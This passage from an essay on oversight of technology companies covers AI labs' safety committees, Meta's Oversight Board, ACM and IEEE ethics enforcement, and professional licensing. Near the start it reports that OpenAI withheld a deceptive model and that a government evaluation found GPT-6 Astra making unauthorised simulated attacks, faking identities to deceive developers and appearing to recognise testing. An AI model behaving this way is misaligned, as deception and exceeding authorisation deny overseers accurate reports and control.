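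The decision is still evidence against the view that companies never hold back a product without outside pressure. It came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But the decision may have cost OpenAI less than it seems. Jackson reports signs that investors were reacting badly to news about unsafe models, so releasing a deceptive model could have been expensive too. OpenAI also plans to build later versions on the same underlying model, which may be why Beaumont calls the decision a delay while others call it a cancellation.

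Jain described the choice as a trade-off. OpenAI wanted a model that stayed within its instructions but wasn't so "lazy" that it gave up whenever a task became difficult. People can reasonably disagree about where that line lies, so it matters who decides. A manager responsible for sales might accept more deception to get a model that finishes more tasks, while a committee that is allowed to consider only the mission should accept less.

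By contrast, OpenAI released its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, with its most powerful hacking abilities limited to trusted testers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that those abilities might reach the level the company calls "critical". Shortly before the release, Not For Private Gain had noted that OpenAI's framework still contained no written safeguards for a model at that level. The committee could have halted the launch anyway, since its power doesn't depend on the thresholds, but it would have had no agreed standard for judging the model.

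Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In some runs it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, so the result doesn't show how it would behave in real use. The report appeared after the launch, so unless the committee already had similar results, it had to judge the release without them.

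Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, but that the company shouldn't have been the one to make it. He points out that a less scrupulous competitor can use the delay to catch up. A committee at OpenAI can't prevent that, just as Axon's board couldn't.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

The nearest precedent for an open clash between the committee and the chief executive is discouraging. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Four days after the dismissal OpenAI announced Altman's return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

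An independent review later found that the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of safety concerns. So this wasn't a safety veto that investors overruled. The review also found that the board had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct didn't require it, and that the directors acted quickly, without giving him a chance to respond.

The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but its decision didn't hold because the directors couldn't make employees stay. If the directors had stood by the decision and everyone who signed the letter had left, they would have controlled an AI laboratory with less than a tenth of its staff, while Microsoft employed the rest and continued the same work. Many employees also owned a stake in OpenAI that the crisis threatened to devalue, so they had a financial reason, as well as loyalty, to want Altman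 back.

Dismissal was also a crude tool. The board could have ordered the company to hold back a particular model, but only if it knew the model existed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The current committee has a formal right to information and can delay a single release without removing anyone. Most employees can accept a postponed launch, which may be why Kolter met no pushback.

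A permanent ban on the model that OpenAI's revenue depended on would be much closer to the events of 2023. Directors would then need to persuade the staff as well as invoke their rights. The old board left employees to choose between a decision it had barely explained and a leader many of them admired. The committee could create the same difficulty if confidentiality kept it from explaining why it had refused a model.

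The staff might now be more receptive. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for "pacing" the development of advanced AI. The petition doesn't show how many would support the committee against Altman, but the directors in 2023 had no comparable sign of support for slowing down.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gives outsiders power over who runs the company rather than what it releases. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders control the general shareholder vote, which chooses the other three.

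The prospectus that Anthropic issued before it sold shares to the public in November 2026 does not state that either the trustees or the board has the right to decide on releases. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

The trustees could still try to stop a model indirectly. Suppose they believe Anthropic is about to release something dangerous, but the three directors chosen by shareholders want to go ahead. If all four directors chosen by the trust agree with the trustees, they can outvote the others and order the chief executive to wait. If one of the four disagrees, the vote goes the other way, and the trustees have to replace that director and call another vote. They have to learn of the danger and do all this before the launch. The trust could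 influence how Anthropic develops over several years, but it is badly suited to stopping an imminent release.

Anthropic's directors would also have more to consider than OpenAI's. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance the interests of its shareholders, the people its work affects and its public mission. Under paragraph 8 of the California memorandum, OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they make decisions about safety. Anthropic's directors could reach the same decision, but a shareholder could more easily argue that they should have weighed the lost sales.

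The trust is stronger on protection from removal. The trustees don't depend on the share price, and several parties would have to agree to change the structure. Frazier still called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people. The founders helped select the first trustees, who may therefore care about Anthropic's mission, find it hard to oppose the founders, or both.

### Binding on posts, advisory on policy

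Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has an Oversight Board whose decisions bind the company within narrow limits. The board reviews individual decisions to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta must carry out its rulings unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies. Meta must reply publicly to these recommendations but is free to refuse them.

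The board meets several of the conditions better than OpenAI's committee does. Meta put $130 million into a trust to pay for the board's first years, so the board can employ its own staff and Meta can't punish it by cutting next year's budget. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about a post. The board also publishes its reasons, so outsiders can see when it has disagreed with Meta.

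A case from Cambodia shows the limits of the Oversight Board's power. In January 2023 the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. Meta left it up because it considered the speech newsworthy. The board overruled Meta, and the company took the video down. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months, but this recommendation was not binding, and Meta declined to follow it.

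Meta also controls much of the information the board needs. When the board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and only partly answered two. Some of the unanswered questions were about how Facebook's design might have spread Trump's posts, and the board could not investigate that itself.

The board also decides few cases, which limits its effect. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions. The number of decisions understates its influence, because one ruling can apply to identical posts and, by the board's own count, Meta has acted or begun to act on most of its recommendations. But this wider influence depends on Meta's willingness to follow the board's advice.

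In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. These changes affected far more posts than the board had ever reviewed. The board later criticised Meta for announcing them hastily and departing from its regular procedure, but it had no power to stop them.

The Oversight Board has since addressed an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The board's own design would be hard to transfer to a product like the station system. A board of that kind could rule that the software had wrongly matched one passenger, and the camera company would have to delete his record. But the cameras would go on scanning everyone else, because the decision to switch them on would count as policy, which the board could not overrule.

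## What the ACM and the IEEE can do to a member who breaks their codes

The camera company can't close the ACM or the IEEE as it can its own ethics board. If the manager belongs to one of these societies, the engineer can complain to people who don't work for the company and have nothing to gain from the station contract. Some of the societies' penalties can badly damage a career, depending on what kind of career it is, so Green's charge that they lack meaningful penalties is only partly right.

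### What members promise

*Bylaws of the Association for Computing Machinery* lists the 25 principles of the ACM's code. Members should avoid harm, respect privacy, take action not to discriminate, and evaluate computer systems thoroughly, including their possible risks. Members who lead others should make the public good the central concern of their work. Under the last principle, members should treat violations of the code as "inconsistent with membership in the ACM".

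The IEEE's code is much shorter and fits on one page. IEEE members promise to put the public's safety, health and welfare first, and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment. They also promise to protect privacy, avoid conflicts of interest, refuse bribes, harass no one and support colleagues in following the code.

The duty to disclose dangers is probably the most useful of these to the engineer. An IEEE member would find it hard to defend hiding test results that show the software raises far more false alarms in poor light. But neither code settles whether the company may scan the crowd at all. The ACM accepts that members must use their judgement, and its preamble describes the code as "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

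### From complaint to penalty at the ACM

Under the procedure that the ACM had in force in August 2022, a disputed case could go through six stages:

1. Someone filed a complaint about a member, normally within 180 days of the alleged breach. The chair of the ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics could accept a later complaint or start one himself.
2. The chair decided whether to pursue the complaint and could drop it at his discretion.
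3. Staff or committee members interviewed people, read documents and made a recommendation, usually aiming to finish within six months. The chair then decided whether the member had broken the code and proposed a penalty.
4. A member who disagreed had a hearing before the Council, the ACM's governing body. The chair could offer a hearing before three randomly chosen Council members instead.
5. The Council voted by secret ballot on whether a breach was more likely than not, whether it justified a penalty, and which one. Each decision needed three-fourths of all Council members, or two of the three on a panel.
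6. The member could appeal to the ACM's President within 30 days. The President's decision was final.

The ACM's possible penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. In between, it could require counselling or community service, suspend the member, or bar them from its conferences, volunteer posts or publications. Critics who claim that the ACM can only expel members are therefore wrong.

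The Council's threshold was high because it was based on all members, including those who were absent. On a council of 20, 15 would have to vote for the penalty. If only 16 attended, two dissenters could block it. An accused member with a few friends on the Council might therefore have had a better chance by refusing a panel.

The ACM has since changed parts of this procedure. Appeals now go to an ACM Appeals Committee instead of the President, and the member must offer new material or other substantive information that might change the decision. *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* (Wolf, 2024) lists an update of the enforcement policy, completed in March 2024, and describes subcommittees that "investigate and decide" complaints. This suggests that small groups now settle cases that could once have gone to the whole Council, which would make penalties easier to impose.

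The 2022 rules also let the ACM's chief executive and the committee's chair decline a complaint if another organisation had "a more substantial interest" in it, or if it was already the subject of a lawsuit or government investigation. This is sensible because the ACM can't search an office or force anyone to testify. But a product dangerous enough to justify a complaint will usually also interest an employer, a regulator or a court, so the ACM could decline many of the cases in which the public has most at stake.

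Even if the ACM accepted a complaint, it would act too late to stop the station system. The inquiry alone could take six months, and the launch is six weeks away.

### From complaint to penalty at the IEEE

The IEEE allows much more time to complain. Under a 2022 copy of its bylaws, people can complain up to five years after the misconduct, or five years after its discovery if nobody could reasonably have found it sooner. The Ethics and Member Conduct Committee can bring a case before a hearing board, which the IEEE's president appoints with the agreement of the Board of Directors. The accused member can present evidence and challenge the evidence against them.

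The hearing board needs a two-thirds vote of those present to find against a member. The directors then review the case and need the same majority to uphold the finding. They can impose a lighter penalty than the hearing board recommended but not a heavier one. The possible penalties are an official reprimand, loss of a senior grade of membership, suspension and expulsion. The directors can choose whether to announce a reprimand, suspension or expulsion to the membership.

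When choosing a penalty, the hearing board and the directors consider how severe the conduct was and how much it harmed the IEEE's interests. The bylaws don't list harm to the public as a separate factor, though it would presumably count towards severity.

The IEEE also has a phone and online reporting line, but only for reports about its own business and activities. It will not review reports about other organisations, "including the employers of members", and it advises members who need help with an employer to seek their own counsel or consult the employer.

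The engineer could still file a complaint against the manager personally, because the bylaws allow complaints against any member. But the manager is carrying out the company's plan, so the IEEE could easily treat her complaint as one about the company. If he isn't a member, neither society can discipline him for the station system.

### The case of Tao Li

The best-documented case in either society shows how much they can do about misconduct within their own activities. Tao Li was a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida. The ACM and the IEEE both received complaints about his conduct around two computer architecture conferences, in 2017 and 2019. In early 2020 they set up a joint committee and hired professional investigators.

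Communications of the ACM's *Upholding ACM's Principles* describes the investigators' findings. Li's graduate student Huixiang Chen had submitted a paper to the 2019 conference, where review was supposed to be confidential. Li repeatedly gave Chen the reviewers' names and scores. He also had Chen draft messages supporting the paper, which Li passed to reviewers to post as their own. Two reviewers posted reviews that Chen had written. When Chen worried that the paper contained incorrect or falsified results, Li coerced him into publishing it.

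For the 2017 conference, Li gave students his reviewer login so they could download other researchers' confidential drafts. The ACM concluded that he had undermined peer review at at least three conferences and tried to obstruct the investigation with false theories and spurious procedural arguments.

The joint committee filed a complaint under the ACM's code. On 11 June 2021 the Council voted unanimously to revoke Li's membership. The ACM also excluded him from all its activities and banned him from publishing in its journals and conference proceedings until 2036. The IEEE expelled him too.

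Some of the conduct in this case dated from 2017, years before the investigation began, and a strict 180-day limit would have excluded it. Discretion to accept late complaints can therefore help complainants as well as the people they accuse. The investigation also depended on records of conference reviews and dozens of messages. An investigator looking into the station system would need the camera company's test results, and the company could refuse to provide them.

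Li belonged to a group of researchers who colluded in peer review. The ACM penalised the others but named only Li, according to Communications of the ACM's *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023). In some cases it also told their employers.

### A penalty that depends on the job

A 15-year publishing ban is a severe penalty for a professor. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and universities consider those publications when they hire and promote. The ACM organises or helps organise about 170 conferences and publishes 60 journals. A young researcher barred from all of them might never get a permanent post.

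The ACM can also enforce such a ban. SIGCHI, its group for research on how people use computers, says that penalties were hard to enforce until recently. Conference chairs and editors now check names against a central database. They ran nearly 400,000 searches in its first year or so and found nobody trying to take a role that a penalty barred them from.

The manager at the camera company doesn't publish papers, so the same ban would barely affect him. Expulsion would end his membership, but he doesn't need it for his job. F, the size of the penalty in the earlier inequality, depends here on who receives it.

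Telling the employer about a violation could hurt a member who works in industry, but only if the employer disapproves of what he did. A university might dismiss a professor who corrupted peer review. But the camera company asked the manager to ship the station system, so a letter from the ACM would give it no reason to punish him.

### What the known cases are about

The ACM rarely uses its code against anyone. It has more than 100,000 members, but Communications of the ACM reported in 2023 that the ACM received only 5 to 10 complaints under the code each year. Two to five of those were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. The article's example of a breach is a conflict of interest at a conference or journal that the ACM doesn't run.

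ACM handles many more complaints under its publishing rules. Its *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* reports 376 complaints from 2017 to 2025. ACM found a violation in 115 of the 183 it had fully resolved. In the 2025 financial year, 62 of the 82 new complaints concerned authorship, including plagiarism, and 14 concerned peer review.

The penalties in these cases can be heavy. The ACM barred one conference organiser for 25 years and another for 10 after organisers added citations of their own work to other people's papers, in a scheme that affected more than 100 papers. It barred a professor for one year because undergraduates had used generative AI to write the reference list for a joint paper and nobody had checked that the references were real.

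The IEEE's public notices give little detail about what happened. In IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership*, the directors announced a five-year suspension for a senior member with university affiliations. They identified the violation only by the number of the broken clause, which forbids harassment and bullying.

The publicised disciplinary cases in both societies concern papers, peer review and the treatment of colleagues. Enforcing the codes in such cases is important, for instance to a researcher whose adviser steals her work. But none of the cases seems to have involved a product that harmed the public, such as a system whose false match led the police to stop a passenger.

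The societies may have handled product cases in secret. The ACM normally keeps proceedings confidential, partly so that people who have made amends can return to the profession. In 2023, when it considered sharing more information about serious cases, a law firm warned of a "significant" risk of a defamation claim, even though the draft policy didn't require the ACM to publish names. Enforcement had already cost more than $125,000 in legal and investigative fees in the second half of 2022 alone.

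Secrecy can't explain everything, though, because with so few complaints under the code, there can't be many hidden cases. Confidential penalties also do little to deter people who never hear of them. If the ACM had privately reprimanded a developer for an unsafe face recognition system, the manager at the camera company would have no reason to behave differently.

### When the IEEE sided with engineers

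For a time the IEEE tried a different way to strengthen its code, by supporting members who got into trouble for following it. This began with three IEEE members who were engineers on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway then under construction around San Francisco. They found safety problems in the design of the automatic train control. Their managers dismissed the problems, so the engineers went to BART's board of directors. BART fired them in about 1972, and they sued. Several later investigations confirmed their concerns.

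The IEEE had a committee on the social implications of technology, and in March 1974 its members voted 16–0 to ask the institute to intervene. In early 1975 the IEEE's lawyers filed an amicus curiae brief, a submission from someone who isn't a party to the case. IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute* sets out its argument, which has three steps:

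1. An engineer has an obligation to protect public safety.
2. Every engineer's employment contract therefore includes an unwritten term that the engineer will do so.
3. An employer who dismisses an engineer for protecting the public breaks that contract.

The lawyers also asked the court to accept professional ethics as relevant evidence. If it had agreed to all this, an engineer fired for raising a danger could have sued the employer for damages and cited the code in support. The code would then have protected engineers without the IEEE having to punish anyone. But the two sides settled, so no judge ruled on the argument.

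In 1977 members of the IEEE's board wanted to enforce its code only by disciplining people who broke it, while the IEEE's United States Activities Board also wanted to support people who lost their jobs for upholding it. In 1978 they compromised on a Member Conduct Committee that would do both.

The committee soon took up the case of Virginia Edgerton, an engineer who had worked on computers for New York City. She had warned that a new police dispatch system would degrade the city's 911 service, and had lost her job. The IEEE supported her. The committee was then almost inactive for 18 years and disciplined a member only once.

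That figure comes from Stephen Unger, a computer scientist at Columbia University who helped write the IEEE's first code of ethics. His article *The Assault on IEEE Ethics Support* (1999) is the most detailed account of what followed. He blames the inactivity on a lack of publicity. He writes that most members didn't know the IEEE had a code of ethics, let alone a committee that could help them.

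### A hotline that lasted a year

In August 1996 the IEEE opened an ethics hotline. Engineers described a problem, usually by email, and an experienced volunteer offered suggestions, normally within a few days. The volunteers gave no legal advice, never told anyone what to do and didn't speak for the IEEE.

The hotline received one or two enquiries a week. Many were routine or concerned academic papers, but some were about dangerous products. One engineer had found that his company's infant respirator had a misplaced valve, which could expose babies to dangerously high lung pressure. A software engineer at a hospital reported that colleagues planned to cut back on testing an intensive care patient monitoring system because they were behind schedule. Another caller had lost his job after insisting on legally required emergency exit lights.

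In two of the serious cases, the volunteers suggested applying to the Member Conduct Committee, and the IEEE's Executive Committee approved support for both engineers, the first to receive it since Edgerton. One of the engineers was probably Salvador Castro, whose company had fired him over a flaw in equipment for infants. According to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, he appealed through the hotline, and a volunteer with medical expertise met him to evaluate his case.

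In a single year, the hotline received reports of the kind of danger that seems to be missing from both societies' publicised disciplinary cases. An engineer who finds a faulty valve usually wants to keep his job and get the company to fix the valve, and filing a complaint against a colleague helps with neither. The camera company's engineer is in much the same position, since getting the manager suspended from the IEEE would not stop the launch or protect her from dismissal.

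In July 1997 the IEEE's Insurance Committee recommended closing the hotline because it was too risky, and in August the Executive Committee closed it. Unger, who chaired the IEEE's Ethics Committee that year, says nobody asked his committee for its side.

### Was the IEEE right to fear lawsuits?

The IEEE's lawyers worried that someone would sue over the hotline. Unger checked with three other organisations that had long experience of giving advice. The main American institute for accountants answered more than 7,000 ethics calls a year. The American Association of University Professors had advised academics about problems at work for decades, and the American Civil Liberties Union handled tens of thousands of requests for help. All three told him nobody had sued them over this work.

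The accountants' record is less reassuring than it looks, because a question about how to apply an accounting rule is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, whereas an engineer's accusation that a manufacturer is endangering babies might. The professors' association is a better comparison because it deals with disputes between employees and employers. The IEEE's own hotline went a year without trouble, but that is little evidence either way.

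Insurance would have limited the risk. In February 1998 a task force appointed by the Executive Committee reported quotes of about $5,000 a year for $1 million of cover. At one or two enquiries a week, that is roughly $50 to $100 per enquiry. The task force praised the Ethics Committee's work and recommended reopening the hotline immediately.

The treasurer replied that the Insurance Committee considered the policies unsatisfactory, but did not explain why. The Executive Committee heard from its lawyer in a closed session and then rejected the recommendation. When Unger asked for a copy of the task force's report, he learned that nobody would be allowed to see it.

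A plan for a support fund also failed. Members would have made voluntary contributions to help engineers fighting their employers over an ethical issue. The IEEE's lawyer suggested asking the tax authorities whether the fund would endanger the institute's charitable status. Someone objected that asking might prompt the authorities to investigate the IEEE's other activities. The lawyer agreed, and nobody authorised him to find another solution.

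Unger was defending his own project and had personal reasons to be angry. But he also had an incentive to take the legal risk seriously, because he had answered many of the enquiries himself and expected to be one of the first people named in any lawsuit.

The IEEE doesn't seem to have published a defence of the closure. The nearest thing to one comes from Wally Read, its president in 1996, who said in 1998 that the institute should stay out of ethical disputes between employers and employees. Walter Elden, a member of the conduct committee at the time, remembers a former president telling the committee much the same. In ETHW's *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*, Elden blames the change largely on leaders who sympathised with business. He gives little evidence for their motives, and he was among those who lost their committee seats.

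There is a reasonable argument for Read's position. The IEEE's constitution forbids it to bargain collectively over pay and working conditions, and defending an employee against an employer can look like a trade union's job. The IEEE's members include managers as well as the engineers who work for them. The IEEE also can't make a company hand over documents, so it might hear only one side and support the wrong person.

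These are good reasons for caution in deciding whom to support, but weaker ones for closing the hotline, where volunteers gave informal advice and took no public position on who was right. The IEEE also risks error when it disciplines members, which it still does.

In 2005 the IEEE added a sentence to its conduct committee's operations manual that kept the committee out of disputes between employees and employers. But the 2022 copy of the bylaws still allows the institute to support engineers whose adherence to the code puts their livelihood at risk, and provides for requests that make allegations against employers. Elden argues that the restriction is invalid because the bylaws outrank the manual. In 2017 he, Unger and other volunteers asked the IEEE to restore both advice and support. They do not seem to have had much success, since the reporting line tells people to consult a lawyer or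 their employer.

### Are the codes only meant to teach?

Some of these critics may expect the wrong thing of a professional code. According to its preamble, the ACM's code is designed to "inspire and guide" everyone in computing. The ethics committee's first duties are to publicise the code, interpret it and teach people to use it. Except in the most severe cases, the ACM wants people who break its rules to learn from the experience and return as useful members of the community. If a code is judged as teaching material, it needs to be clear and widely read, and it doesn't matter that few people lose their membership over it.

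The International Federation for Information Processing, which brings together computing societies from many countries, has adopted the code as its own. But the experiment by McNamara and colleagues found no sign that briefly reading it changes developers' decisions. A university course built around the code might have more effect.

The ACM itself uses enforcement as well as education, and the same preamble makes the code a basis for remedies when people break it. In the year to June 2024, the ethics committee listed one date for regular meetings and dozens of meetings on complaints, so its members put a good deal of unpaid work into enforcement. As far as the committee knew, only four of its 21 members came from industry, which may make it harder for the committee to judge what a developer with a launch date could reasonably have done.

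Teaching also helps only people who are free to act on what they learn. The engineer at the camera company already thinks the station system is wrong. She needs someone to take her side, and teaching her more about the code won't give her that.

### Binding everyone who publishes

In *On the Ethics of Misapplying a Code of Ethics* (2024), Wolf and Flick, the chair and vice-chair of the ACM's ethics committee, consider extending the codes to everyone who publishes in the societies' journals. They estimate that the ACM and the IEEE's Computer Society together represent no more than half a million computing professionals, and most people in the field belong to neither. Under the wider rule, an author who had never joined either society could lose the right to publish for breaking the code.

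A publishing ban would have some effect on AI. Researchers at large companies publish papers, and the IEEE's Computer Society co-sponsors CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision. A ban would matter to a scientist who develops face recognition and wants to publish there. But several of the most important machine learning conferences belong to neither society, so an AI researcher could often publish elsewhere, and most developers don't publish at all. Wolf and Flick accept that the idea reaches only some computing professionals and that a publishing ban matters most to academics.

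Enforcing the codes more broadly would also require the societies to judge far more than papers. They can check plagiarism by comparing two texts. To decide whether an employer had used an author's research for unfair surveillance, they would need facts that the employer controls and a more precise rule than "respect privacy". Wolf and Flick question applying the codes worldwide because the societies developed them entirely in English.

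The codes don't apply to companies either. Wolf and Flick imagine the ACM investigating Alphabet over YouTube's recommendations, and ask who would conduct the interviews and whether employees could speak without fear of retaliation. The ACM could publicly criticise a company, but large technology companies support its conferences generously and might withdraw that support. The societies might therefore treat their sponsors more leniently than everyone else.

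Wolf and Flick suggest that the societies could "name and praise" companies that follow good practices, and could develop ways to verify that those practices work. This avoids most of the legal risk, and a company that wants to recruit idealistic graduates might value the praise. The camera company could decide that the station contract was worth more than the praise and not apply.

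## Licences: why a medical sanction ends a career and a computing one does not

The American Medical Association can expel a doctor who breaks its code of ethics, but the doctor can keep seeing patients. Membership is voluntary and most American doctors don't belong, so the association has about as much power over a surgeon as the ACM has over a software developer. The state medical board has more power over a surgeon because it issues licences and can take them away.

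In every US state it is a crime to practise medicine without a licence. Once a board revokes a doctor's licence, a hospital that kept him at work would be helping him break the law, so the board doesn't need his employer or patients to agree with its decision. Ohio law also lets the state board discipline a doctor for violating the American Medical Association's code, including by revoking his licence, even if he never joined the association. No comparable law backs the ACM's code.

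### From complaint to revocation

Suppose a surgeon injures three patients in a year during routine gallbladder operations, and one of them complains to the state board. Procedures differ between states, but the case would usually go like this:

1. Staff check that the board licenses the surgeon and that the complaint, if true, would be a breach of the state's medical practice law. They close complaints about matters such as rudeness.
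2. An investigator collects the medical records and interviews witnesses. Another surgeon reviews the operations.
3. The board closes the case, negotiates a settlement or files formal charges.
4. If there are charges, the surgeon has a hearing, with lawyers and witnesses, before a judge or a panel of board members.
5. The board decides on a penalty, and the surgeon can appeal to a court.

A medical board can usually force a hospital to hand over its records, but the ACM can't force an employer to do the same. If a surgeon seems to be an immediate danger, the board can also suspend their licence before the hearing.

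Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University who wants a similar system for AI engineers, lists the penalties available to medical boards: fines, censure, extra training, probation, suspension, revocation and limits on the kind of work a doctor may do. A board might forbid a surgeon to operate but let him keep seeing patients in a clinic, which would deal with the danger without ending his career.

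In Britain the General Medical Council (GMC), which keeps the register of doctors, investigates complaints and refers the serious ones to a tribunal service that operates separately from its investigators. The tribunal decides whether the GMC has proved the facts and whether those facts make the doctor unfit to practise. If so, it can impose conditions, suspend the doctor for up to a year or erase the doctor from the register. An erased doctor must wait at least five years before applying to return.

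### Lawsuits and hospital privileges

The injured patient can also sue for malpractice. She has to show that the surgeon's work fell below the standard of his profession and that this caused her injury, and she normally needs another doctor to testify to both. If she wins, the surgeon's insurer usually pays, and the surgeon keeps his licence unless the board acts separately.

Malpractice suits affect employers too. Sharma points out that hospitals often pay for their doctors' insurance, which gives managers a reason not to push doctors into careless work. Many hospitals also hold regular reviews of patient deaths, partly to check whether malpractice was the cause.

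A hospital can act faster than a board or a court by withdrawing the surgeon's privileges (permission to treat patients there). To make it harder for the surgeon to move to another hospital, the US government keeps a National Practitioner Data Bank of malpractice payments, licence penalties and serious hospital sanctions. Hospitals must check it when they appoint a doctor and at least every two years afterwards, according to Public Citizen's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2019-2021*. Checking is optional for state boards, and patients can't look up their own doctor.

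| Who acts | What the surgeon loses | Can he still practise? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical society | Membership | Yes |
| Court, in a malpractice suit | Money, mostly his insurer's | Yes |
| Hospital | Permission to treat patients there | Yes, if another hospital takes him |
| State board, by revocation | His licence | Not in that state, and other states can act on the revocation |

### How often boards act

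Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, regularly ranks the state boards by how many serious disciplinary actions they take for every 1,000 doctors they license. The latest edition, Public Citizen's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, puts Ohio first with 1.82 a year and Indiana last with 0.17. If those rates held throughout a 30-year career and no doctor faced more than one action, about 5.5% of Ohio's doctors would face one, compared with 0.5% of Indiana's. The national rate also dipped, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How well is the public protected from bad doctors?*

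The ACM investigates at most five cases a year under its code, among more than 100,000 members. Even Indiana's rate is more than three times as high. The comparison is rough, since a careless surgeon can do more obvious harm than most computer scientists.

Robert Oshel, a former official at the data bank who helped write an earlier ranking, told The Hospitalist that there was no evidence that doctors were worse in one state than in another. He blamed the differences on uneven enforcement, boards dominated by doctors, and small budgets. A tenfold gap is hard to explain by the quality of the doctors. But we can't tell the right rate from the rankings, and Ohio might be too harsh. Wisconsin came eighth in 2019–2021, with about 36 serious actions a year. Its Department of Safety and Professional Services celebrated the result in *Wisconsin receives top 10 ranking for protecting patients* as protection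 from an "extremely small percentage of physicians". If dangerous doctors are that rare, a low rate could be about right.

Better evidence comes from doctors whom state boards already had reason to investigate. In 2011 Public Citizen examined 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or withdrawn their privileges over about two decades. State boards had taken no action against 55% of them. Some hospitals may have overreacted, but these judgements came from colleagues who had seen the doctors' work.

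David Studdert and colleagues found in 2016 that about 1% of American doctors accounted for 32% of paid malpractice claims over ten years. In a later study, more than 90% of the doctors with at least five paid claims were still practising, and those with many claims were more likely than others to move into solo practice, where fewer colleagues would see their mistakes. A payment doesn't prove incompetence, because insurers sometimes settle weak cases when a trial would cost more, and a neurosurgeon will attract more claims than a dermatologist of equal skill. Still, five payments seem a good reason for a medical board to investigate.

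Boards can also act too late. In 1976 a British court convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor, of forging prescriptions for an opioid he was addicted to. The GMC sent him a warning and let him keep practising. A public inquiry later estimated that he had murdered about 250 patients, most of them after the warning. Nothing in the drug case pointed to murder, but the inquiry's chair, Janet Smith, criticised the GMC for a culture that put doctors' interests ahead of patients'.

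### Discipline by colleagues

Sharma accepts much of the criticism of American boards. She quotes complaints that they are "understaffed, overworked and poorly funded" and that discipline is "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated". More money would help a board with a backlog of cases, but not one whose members sympathise with a surgeon because they have had bad days in the operating theatre themselves.

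Doctors on the boards have sometimes been much stricter with outsiders than with each other. Sharma describes licensing rules that required a doctor's involvement in care that didn't need one, which protected doctors from competition and made care harder to get. She proposes that a board for AI engineers draw half its members from outside the practice, and that a separate government agency enforce the standards. Britain has moved in the same direction since Shipman, and half of the GMC's governing council are now lay people.

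A licence makes F, the size of the penalty in the earlier inequality, very large, while an inactive board keeps p, the chance of the penalty, low. Even a small chance of losing a whole career may still be a strong deterrent. Low rates of discipline show that patients can't rely on the board to have removed bad doctors, but they don't prove that licences fail to deter, since nobody can count the operations that went well because a surgeon was worried about the board.

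### Texas licenses software engineers

In June 1998 Texas became the first US state to recognise software engineering as a branch of engineering that needed a licence. The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society were then working on a guide to what every software engineer should know, and the ACM's leaders saw that it could become the basis for a licensing exam.

The ACM's council opposed licensing in 1999. It argued that knowledge of how to build reliable software was too immature, so a licence would falsely assure the public of competence. It also thought a system designed for civil engineers would shut out many of the best software engineers. The next year the ACM left its joint committee with the Computer Society, which finished the guide without it.

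A national exam took much longer. NCEES, the council that runs licensing exams for American engineers, first offered one in 2013. The Computer Society, IEEE-USA, the Texas board and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) developed it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Only 81 people took the exam in the first five sittings, and 19 registered for the sixth. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 new candidates over two consecutive sittings, and it dropped this one after April 2019.

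IEEE-USA InSight blamed the low turnout partly on a rule that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam, which many competent software engineers had the wrong background for. That supports the ACM's worry about shutting out good people.

The larger reason is probably that hardly anyone needed the licence. Most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products from licensing, so a developer at a software company could ignore the exam and lose nothing. A medical student who skipped the licensing exams could never work as a doctor. We can learn from the American experiment that few people will study for an optional licence, but not much about what would happen with a compulsory one.

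Park (2026) notes in *What makes software development engineering* that some Canadian provinces reserve the title "software engineer" for people with an engineering licence. A company can avoid such a rule by calling the same job "software developer". Alberta dropped the restriction in 2023, after technology companies complained that it made recruiting harder.

### The engineer's seal

A licensed engineer puts her seal on the final plans for a bridge or a large public building to certify that she prepared them or supervised the work. The authorities won't issue a permit without the seal, so she can stop the project by refusing to sign. If she signs carelessly, she can lose her licence.

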